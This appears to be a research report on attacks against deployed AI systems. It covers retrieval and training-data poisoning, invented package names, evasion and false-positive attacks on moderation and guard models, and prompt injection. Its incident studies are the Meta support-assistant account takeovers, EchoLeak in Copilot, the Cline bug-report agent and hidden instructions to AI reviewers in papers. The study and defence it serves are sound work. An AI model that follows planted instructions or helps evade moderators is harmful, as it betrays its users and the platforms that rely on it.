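In retrieval poisoning, the attacker changes what the model reads before it answers. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the attacker needs no access to training. A typical retrieval system selects the documents that most closely match the question, so a poisoned document has to match closely and contain the answer the attacker wants. It doesn't need to contain instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not find it.

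*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. Those five documents affect only one question, or a group of similar ones, so an attacker who wants to corrupt a whole subject needs many more. But an attacker often knows which question matters, such as which bank account a supplier uses. Anyone who can edit a staff wiki, file a support ticket or upload a PDF may be able to add to the documents a company's model searches.

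A chatbot that searches the web uses the whole web as its document store, which is the main reason mass-produced propaganda can affect its answers within days of publication.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes little or nothing of its own. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it has about 150 sites and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Several groups of researchers have concluded that the network's main audience is AI models, and they call the tactic "LLM grooming".

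The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

A second test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the disinformation, and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites, usually while warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using prompts designed to get around safety filters, and not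 separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false.

Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are scarce, and found little evidence of successful grooming. But the two explanations are compatible. An attacker who invents an event creates a data void, because no honest outlet has reported it.

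The Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested newer models on this kind of question. GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites, both inside and outside the Pravda network, promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of them. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases (about a fifth of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about a third). When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI states had not happened, Mistral once answered yes without a caveat, but its answers varied when GDI repeated the question, and one found no evidence for the claim. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

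The rates at which models repeat a claim range from 5% to 70%, mainly because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as repetition. Ordinary users will rarely see such answers because they seldom ask about obscure villages, but a military analyst might ask about them every day.

GDI also blocked 191 known sites in Claude's searches. The number of matched answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the same claims also reach models through sites that are not on the list.

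All these tests used chatbots that can search the web, so they are mostly evidence of retrieval poisoning. There is less evidence of training-data poisoning. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported Pravda content in Common Crawl and signs that models had absorbed some of it. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data.

Other Russian operators have similar plans. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. For one project aimed at Germany, the agency planned about 200,000 web pages to influence search engines and chatbots. It also commissioned at least three imitations of Wikipedia for Armenia, which the hosting company later blocked.

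### Invented packages and hostile connectors

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for somebody to install it, a technique known as slopsquatting. The attacker needs no access to the model or its data, because the model already makes the mistake.

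In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues later found that 19.7% of the packages that code-writing models recommended did not exist. The average was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones, and the models invented more than 205,000 different names. Some of the tested models are several years old, so current rates may be quite different. As of July 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that used a package name invented by a model. The danger is greater with coding agents that install packages themselves, because no programmer has to look at the name.

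Attackers can also use connectors, which link an agent to outside software. A malicious connector can run its own code with whatever access the firm has given it. It can also hide instructions in its description and results, which the model reads. Natanzi and Tang count such tampering as a supply-chain attack, along with compromised plug-ins. A safe connector can become malicious after a firm installs it if an attacker takes over its supplier and publishes an update.

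### Cost, persistence and detection

Fendley and colleagues judge poisoning attacks partly by how much data they need, how well they survive further training, and how well they avoid detection. The same criteria apply to attacks outside training.

| Route | What the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | 250 documents for gibberish in tests; about half a million for a reliable command backdoor | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | Very hard; filters check form, and the model passes normal tests |
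| Fine-tuning data | A way to supply examples, such as a contractor's job | Until the firm retrains or replaces the model | Hard; each example can look harmless |
| Downloaded model | The skill and computing power to alter a model, and people who trust it | As long as the firm uses the file | Hard for a backdoor, easier for malicious code |
| Document store or web search | About five documents per question in tests | Until someone removes the documents or the system stops selecting them | Moderate; an answer can often be traced to its source |
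| Package or connector | An unused name, or control of a supplier's account | Until someone removes it, though stolen data cannot be recovered | Easiest; ordinary security tools can scan code |

Retrieval poisoning is the most practical way to produce one chosen false answer quickly. The attacker can ask the question to check whether it worked, and revise the documents if it did not. An attacker who poisons web text has to wait for a developer to train on it and release a model, and cannot choose which developer. But if the poisoned text succeeds in planting a backdoor, it could reach every organisation that uses the model.

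Most firms that deploy models can inspect their own document stores and packages, but they must rely on the supplier of a rented model to inspect its pretraining data. They can still control what the model can do. A backdoored agent like the one Hu and colleagues built has to issue a command before it can do harm, and software that blocks unapproved downloads would stop that command regardless of what triggered it.

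## How can attackers exploit content moderation run by language models?

A firm can limit the harm from a backdoored agent by restricting its tools, but this doesn't stop attackers from exploiting a model that moderates social media posts. Such a model may have no tools, because it only outputs verdicts. Attackers want to influence those verdicts, perhaps to keep forbidden posts up or to get a rival's lawful posts taken down, and anyone with an account can write text that the model has to read.

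### From a post to a verdict

Platforms have long moderated posts with classifiers, programs that learn to recognise violations from labelled examples. A language model can instead work from the platform's written policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how this works in research at Meta. Software joins a task instruction, the policy and the post into a single input. Their example also includes the account's name, biography, follower count and recent posts, so the account's owner writes much of what the model reads. The model works through the policy step by step and gives a verdict. The post counts as a violation if

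Pr(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the platform sets. A lower τ catches more violations but also more lawful posts.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this method appeals to platforms because they can change their rules by editing a sentence, without retraining a model. Some developers publish guard models, which are built to classify content as allowed or forbidden. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of harmful categories and labels content safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy a developer writes and outputs an explanation with its decision. Companies also put guard models in front of chatbots to screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers.

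If a post is judged to break the rules, the platform can remove it, limit its reach or ban the account, and the account's owner can usually appeal. Many platforms also send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, according to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026). That safeguard works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that once a model had written out its reasoning, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, because the reasoning already contained the conclusion. Averaging over several runs gave more useful scores. Without such a correction, a post that fools the model may never reach a human reviewer.

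### Meta's change in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to combine older AI tools with human moderators from outside firms such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on those firms.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of review for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives 90% as the target for all content review, but Wallace and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation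 rollout is too fast* both limit it to certain categories. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for some of this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers.

Meta said people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It argued that AI was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where adversaries keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. A model can check more posts than people can, but it may not be better at handling someone who is trying to deceive it, and researchers outside Meta have found serious weaknesses.

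### Disguising forbidden posts

People who advertise gambling or sell drugs online have long used misspellings, sound-alike words and slang that outsiders don't know to evade moderation. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models moderate posts when the writer can keep revising them. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, collected 5,002 posts that had passed moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms before users reported them. The posts included pornography, abuse, spam, gambling, fraud and advertising that lures users to other services.

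The researchers first had each model judge the original posts. They then had another model rewrite the posts over 12 rounds, keeping a new strategy only if it worked better than the last. A rewrite succeeded if the moderator passed it and its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success after 12 rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
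| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The first column is a poor guide to ordinary posts, because the researchers chose posts that had already got past a real platform's moderation. The increase is more informative, since the moderators had the same instructions both times. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, and pornography the easiest, at 91.7%. Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled. This lowered the attack's success rate by three percentage points against one model and slightly raised it against the other two.

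The test gave the attacker an advantage by letting the rewriting system read the moderator's explanation of each verdict, whereas a user whose post is removed usually learns little more than which rule it broke. The choice of rewriting model also made a large difference, and an attacker can choose one that does not refuse the task. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrites by an older DeepSeek model succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for GPT-5.5, which mostly refused, returned warnings or made the posts harmless.

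Guard models have similar weaknesses. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 15 of them. Simple changes such as typos, camouflaged keywords, ciphers and veiled wording were enough to evade most of the models. A single token chosen to mislead the model deceived them 44.5% of the time on average. The study tested guard models as filters for conversations with chatbots, and developers have released newer ones since. The same tricks carry over easily to posts, because the writer of a post controls every word.

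### Making lawful posts look forbidden

An attacker can also try to cause false positives, in which a moderator blocks something the rules allow. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) tested this attack on guard models. Adding a string of about 30 characters to legitimate requests made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of them. The requests included general questions, programming tasks and maths problems.

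To make such a string, the researchers' program started with an openly dangerous request, such as one for bomb-building instructions. It then replaced and deleted tokens over many rounds, favouring versions that were shorter and less obviously dangerous but still set off the guard model. One example was 22 characters of near-nonsense that contained fragments of words about bombs but might look like a typing error at a glance.

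This version of the attack requires the guard model's parameters, which anyone can download for Llama Guard 3. Using trial and error alone, the researchers still blocked about 85% of requests when they put the string at the beginning or end. With GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, they blocked at most 15.5% of requests. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests on GPT-4o. Two existing defences weakened the attack on guard models, but they also cut the share of unsafe requests the filter caught to below 30%.

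Zhang and colleagues attacked a filter that screens requests to a chatbot. Their attacker has to get the string into the victim's own requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template, the saved text that the victim's software adds to each request. On a social network, a rival cannot normally edit someone else's post, but the attack could still work if the moderator also reads other people's comments under the post, or if a campaign's supporters copy a caption supplied by the attacker. The attacker would also have to manage without access to the platform's model, unless the platform uses one that anyone can download. The study is therefore strong evidence that a few characters can trigger false alarms in a guard model, but much weaker evidence that someone could silence a chosen account this way.

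A more direct method is to take over the account and post whatever will get it banned. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but she made no progress until the New York Times intervened. Attackers can also steal accounts by deceiving a model, as in May 2026, when hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to get into thousands of Instagram accounts.

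### Writing to the moderator

A post can also address the model directly, for example with a fake policy update that exempts the post. Neumann and colleagues cite this kind of prompt injection as one reason a written policy cannot guarantee how a model will behave. As with the hidden line in the job applicant's CV, training only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Some of the attacks Bassani and Sanchez tried on guard models also exploited the models' tendency to follow instructions or play a role.

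If the moderating model only outputs a verdict, a prompt injection can do little more than keep one post from being removed. The risk grows if the model can also ban accounts or answer appeals.

Attackers may also be able to influence the moderator through comments on its verdicts. In some workflows, the model reconsiders its verdict after a human reviewer comments on it. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this step by having each model judge whether a post was hateful, then giving it a fabricated reviewer comment that argued for the wrong answer. "Whitewashing" comments defended hateful posts as jokes or quotations, for example, while "smearing" comments claimed to find coded prejudice in harmless ones.

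On one set of social media posts, simply contradicting GPT-5.1 lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 83.9% to 80.5%. A comment that both shifted the definition of hate speech and misrepresented the post lowered it to 63.4%. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5.1 on honest input, but its accuracy fell further, from 84.8% to 43.7%, when the comment only shifted the definition.

Most models were easier to push towards removing harmless posts than towards keeping hateful ones. On a second set of posts, GPT-5.1 correctly cleared 77% of the harmless ones before the combined attack and 45% after it. Its accuracy on hateful posts fell less, from 76% to 61%. The researchers then added a comment supporting the correct verdict ahead of the false comment. In the two smaller models they tested, this restored accuracy on hateful posts to about 99%, but the models still classed at least three-quarters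 of harmless posts as hateful.

An attacker would have to be a reviewer or control a reviewer's account to use this attack as Lu and colleagues designed it. But if a platform's model also reads users' reports and appeals, any user could supply the misleading argument. For example, a group could file many reports arguing that a rival's harmless post is secretly hateful.

### One model in place of thousands of reviewers

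Human reviewers are also easy to fool, and attackers have always exploited that. But reviewers differ in their knowledge, attention and reading of the rules, and an attacker cannot choose which of them will see a post, whereas a model with fixed settings will usually classify the same text the same way.

Suppose a scammer wants to publish 1,000 copies of an advertisement, and each human reviewer has a 20% chance of missing it. If a different reviewer checks each copy, about 200 get through. Now suppose a single model checks every copy and misses 20% of possible wordings. The scammer tries different wordings from throwaway accounts until one passes, which takes five attempts on average, and then posts 1,000 copies of that wording. If nothing else stops the copies, all 1,000 get through. The model and the reviewers have the same average error rate, but the scammer can find one of the model's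 errors in advance and reuse it.

Tests by Jian and colleagues support the idea that attackers can reuse a moderator's errors. They looked for strategies that worked on whole groups of similar posts, and in 139 of 229 groups the average success rate was above 80%. Switching moderators helped only partly, because rewrites developed against one of three leading models got past the other two about half the time without further changes. Attacks are even easier when a platform uses a public guard model, because the attacker can practise on a private copy and leave no failed posts for the platform to notice.

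Real platforms are harder targets than the scammer example suggests. They can detect identical copies, new accounts that behave alike and repeated failures from one source. Reviewers are also less independent than the example assumes, since they follow the same rulebook. And a platform that discovers a trick can block it everywhere at once by changing the policy text or the model, whereas Liu and colleagues report that training expert reviewers typically takes a couple of months. So Meta may be right that AI suits areas where adversaries keep changing tactics, provided it notices new tricks quickly, which it can't do when nobody reports a disguised post.

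It is also unclear how many of the rewritten posts people would have caught. Jian and colleagues showed annotators 438 rewrites that had passed a model, and the annotators judged 81% of them still harmful. But the annotators were checking whether a known harmful meaning had survived, which is easier than spotting a harmful post in a queue of unrelated ones.

### Elections and the cost of a wrongful ban

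Influence campaigns could evade moderation to keep false or abusive posts up for longer and to avoid losing accounts that took months to build. Forcing the removal of other people's posts or accounts would be most useful to them when timing matters, as a recent error by Meta shows. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and that its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly suspended the account.

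Meta called this a mistake, and it involved a security system rather than a model judging posts. But if a burst of automated activity can get an account suspended, a rival might try to cause such a burst on purpose. A ninety-minute suspension would usually be a minor nuisance, but it could ruin a one-day campaign.

The other case arose during Brazil's presidential election, when President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered it to treat both candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Federal prosecutors later sued the company. Meta told the court about 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

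Ordinary users wait longer for a decision on an appeal. Constantin describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, took a week to reject their appeal and told them they could not request another review. An attacker who could trigger such a ban would probably not need to do it again.

Successful attacks could bring the platform fines, lawsuits and lost customers, along with more scams that drive users away. Adjusting the threshold τ does not solve the problem, because lowering it to stop disguised posts makes it easier for attackers to get lawful posts removed, while raising it to protect lawful posts makes it easier to disguise forbidden ones. Human review of appeals reduces the damage from wrongful removals, but it does not catch forbidden posts that the model has passed.

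### Wrongful removals and deliberate attacks

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee called the change a "mess". Employees also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It had earlier blamed its older tools for all five bans the New York Times had asked about.

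Meta and its employees disagree about moderation errors, and both sides have limited evidence. Staff see individual failures but cannot easily tell how common they are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The count does not separate wrongful bans from justified ones, and more people may have started reporting them.

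Meta's figures are relative. For every 100 cases that people decided wrongly in a test, the models decided about 87 wrongly, but Meta has not said how many cases there were or how it chose them. An average over ordinary posts is also a poor measure of how well a model resists deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the cases where the model fails. A system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall and still pass most posts that someone had rewritten several times to deceive it. The 10% figure also leaves out any disguised post that fools both the model and the people who label the test, because it is not counted as a missed violation.

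Meta also said in March that early versions of its moderation systems had found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Scammers try to avoid detection, so this is evidence in the systems' favour, but the figure doesn't show how many attempts they missed.

The wrongful removals don't show that attackers are exploiting the models either. Apart from the seized accounts, the reported cases look like ordinary mistakes. They do show that automated systems can remove prominent accounts at critical moments, and a removal forced by an attacker could look just like one of these mistakes to the platform.

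A useful test would let skilled people revise posts against the live system and would count both the forbidden posts they got through and the lawful ones they got removed. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged Meta to publish its results from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They also welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to horrifying material. In its March announcement, Meta promised rigorous testing but gave no success rate for attackers who adapt.

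## How have AI assistants in customer service and office work been turned against their owners?

Meta's support assistant could change users' accounts, unlike its moderation models, which can only judge what users post. In the spring of 2026, attackers used the assistant to take over thousands of other people's accounts. The case is unusually well documented because Meta had to explain it to state officials in the US.

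### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

People locked out of an Instagram account have often struggled to reach anyone at Meta who can help. In March 2026, Meta gave all Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. The company promised "Solutions, not just suggestions" on the assistant's product page, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

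Pro-Iranian hackers later posted on the messaging service Telegram a video of an attack. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker first made the connection appear to come from the target's home area and requested a password reset. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password. The attacker needed neither the old password nor access to the victim's email. TechCrunch confirmed that the inbox in the video had received a code, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*.

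According to Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, more than six weeks later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Over the last weekend of May, hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Meta confirmed the White House hack but disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video estimated that the names they had stolen would resell for more than half a million dollars.

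A Meta spokesman said on June 1 that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. These reports don't prove that the fix had failed, because some victims may have been late to notice an earlier takeover, and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to claim that the method still works.

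Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, counts 37 users there who had not turned on two-factor authentication, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta called the number an upper bound because the owners themselves may have entered some of the accounts.

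Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats the total as covering only the United States, but the Maine filing does not limit it to the country. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population but only 0.3% of the affected users. The total therefore probably includes many people abroad, unless the attackers concentrated on other states.

Anyone who entered an account could read its private messages, see the owner's date of birth and contact details, and find linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

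### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports differed on whether it had protected anyone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said that the attackers had bypassed it entirely. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the new email address had let them complete the second check.

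Both were probably wrong. The hackers said their method failed against accounts with a second factor, and they had more reason to exaggerate its power than to play it down. Meta also said in its letter that the method failed against these accounts. Engadget corrected its article on June 10 to explain that attackers had triggered password resets on such accounts without getting in. The confusion is understandable because the attack did involve a one-time code, but that code only proved that the attacker could read mail at the new address.

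### The model or its authority?

Meta wrote that the support tool had "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address in a request matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent a password reset link to the unknown address instead of rejecting the request.

Security experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) described the attack as prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. Willison's view is more convincing, because the attackers didn't need to disguise an instruction as something else. The assistant already offered to change email addresses and reset passwords, and the attackers asked it to do so on someone else's account.

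The breach was possible because Meta gave the assistant authority without a reliable check on who was using it. The same attack would have worked on a web form with boxes for a username and an email address if that check had been missing. With the check in place, the software would not have sent the link, even if the model had been far easier to trick. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift made a similar point to Reuters, saying that the model had privileged actions without privileged access controls.

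Meta's explanation is consistent with this criticism, although it sounds like a defence. The assistant worked properly only if the identity check is not counted as part of it, and an account recovery tool is not much use without an identity check.

A stricter model might have turned away some of the attackers, but it could not have reliably told them from real owners, since an owner who has lost access to an old email address writes much the same message as a thief. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Human agents are vulnerable too, as Ian Goldin of the security research group Black Lotus Labs told Krebs on Security, and thieves used to bribe telecom employees to help them steal similar usernames. However, bribing or deceiving an employee gets only that person's help, whereas anyone who read the instructions could exploit this gap.

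Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity before logging in again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The fixed check will also turn away honest users who no longer have their old email address, so Meta will need another way to identify them.

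### EchoLeak

The Instagram attackers had to chat with the assistant themselves, but an attacker could exploit Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing its user. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's messages and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the firm Aim Security, discovered a flaw called EchoLeak that let a single email make Copilot send private data to an outsider.

The employee who received the malicious email didn't have to click anything. Copilot could retrieve the email when the employee asked it a question, and the attack could then extract anything in the model's input, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack abused Copilot's access to whatever the employee could read.

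Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the email passed a classifier built to detect hidden instructions and the attack then evaded a filter that removes links. Getting past several defences in a row is harder than persuading a support bot to do its normal job.

The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft rated it critical. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June.

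Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft said that no attacker had reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked against a commercial product. Microsoft runs the service and is well placed to look for traces of an attack, but it has an interest in finding none, and outsiders cannot inspect its records.

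### The theft of a coding tool's release credentials

An attack on the makers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs, went further. In December 2025, they set up an agent based on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an instruction in a report's title could make it run an attacker's code.

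Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent could read the company's code and write to bug reports, but could not change the code or publish anything. However, it shared temporary files with the software that built Cline's nightly test releases. By tampering with those files, an attacker could take over the build and steal publishing credentials that also worked for Cline's main releases. A review of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this route.

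Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026 (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He tried three more times to get the company's attention, then published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one active. The next day somebody wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline assured him that it had revoked every old token.

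On February 17, an unknown person used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on users' computers without asking them. Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). This is close to Cline's usual rate of 90,000 downloads a week, reported in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), so the attacker did not need to lure anyone.

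The damage was slight, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered version did not start it. Cline found no sign that anyone had exposed users' data. Someone with the same token could have distributed malware, though not through Cline's extensions for code editors, because the company had successfully replaced the publishing tokens for those.

The theft probably began with a prompt injection, but the evidence is circumstantial. Khan had seen suspicious failures in the nightly releases between January 31 and February 3, and thought the bug-report agent was the attacker's most obvious way in. He had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's public test before he announced it and exploited the same weakness in the real project.

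Cline stopped its release software from using shared temporary files and finally revoked the right token. It also set up the release software to prove its identity each time it publishes to npm, instead of relying on a stored password.

Browser agents can have similar gaps in the software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser. The extension waited for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was genuine. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This was a demonstration, with no known victims. As in the Instagram breach, an attacker would not have to deceive the model, because the software had already accepted the request as the user's.

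### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Researchers have begun to use language models to review papers for journals and conferences, and some authors have tried to exploit this to get favourable reviews. According to *Publish to Perish* (2025), readers discovered in June 2025 that several papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before formal review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. An audit the following month found 18 such papers.

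*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) classifies instructions that researchers hid in their manuscripts for the AI models used in peer review. The instructions were usually in white or microscopic type, which people overlook but software extracts with the rest of the text. Ten were instructions to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any weaknesses. Three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and some of the others listed strengths the model should praise.

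The authors put instructions in the papers themselves to try to abuse the reviewer's say over publication. The harm is hard to establish, because the 18 papers alone don't show whether a reviewer gave one to a model or whether the instruction changed a decision. Controlled tests suggest that the method can work. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted fixed instructions and ones they had refined against a simulated reviewer, and frequently got full marks from leading models.

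Journals can check files for text that is not visible on the page, and Zhou and colleagues propose a simple detector, but this catches only the crudest attempts. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Papers rewritten this way contain no hidden instructions to detect, and it may be impossible to distinguish good writing from manipulation. Having a human reviewer read the paper and decide is more reliable.

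Companies that use models to assess CVs, supplier bids or insurance claims have the same problem, and may find it harder to discover. Anyone can examine a paper on a public website, but normally only the bidder and the buyer see a bid.

### What the failures cost

How much a company lost depended a good deal on whether attackers or friendly researchers found the weakness first, and on how quickly the company acted.

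| Case | Earliest dated abuse or report | Repair | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Abuse from April 17, 2026 | May 31, 2026 | Up to 20,225 accounts entered |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Report in January 2025 | May 2025 | No known theft |
| Cline | Report on January 1, 2026 | Agent removed February 9; last token revoked February 17 | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised version |

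Microsoft was the slowest of the three and apparently suffered the least, which looks partly like luck, since Aim Labs kept its discovery private until the fix was ready. Cline could have avoided the incident by removing one agent during the 39 days between Khan's first report and his publication. It later told Khan that its response had been unacceptable.

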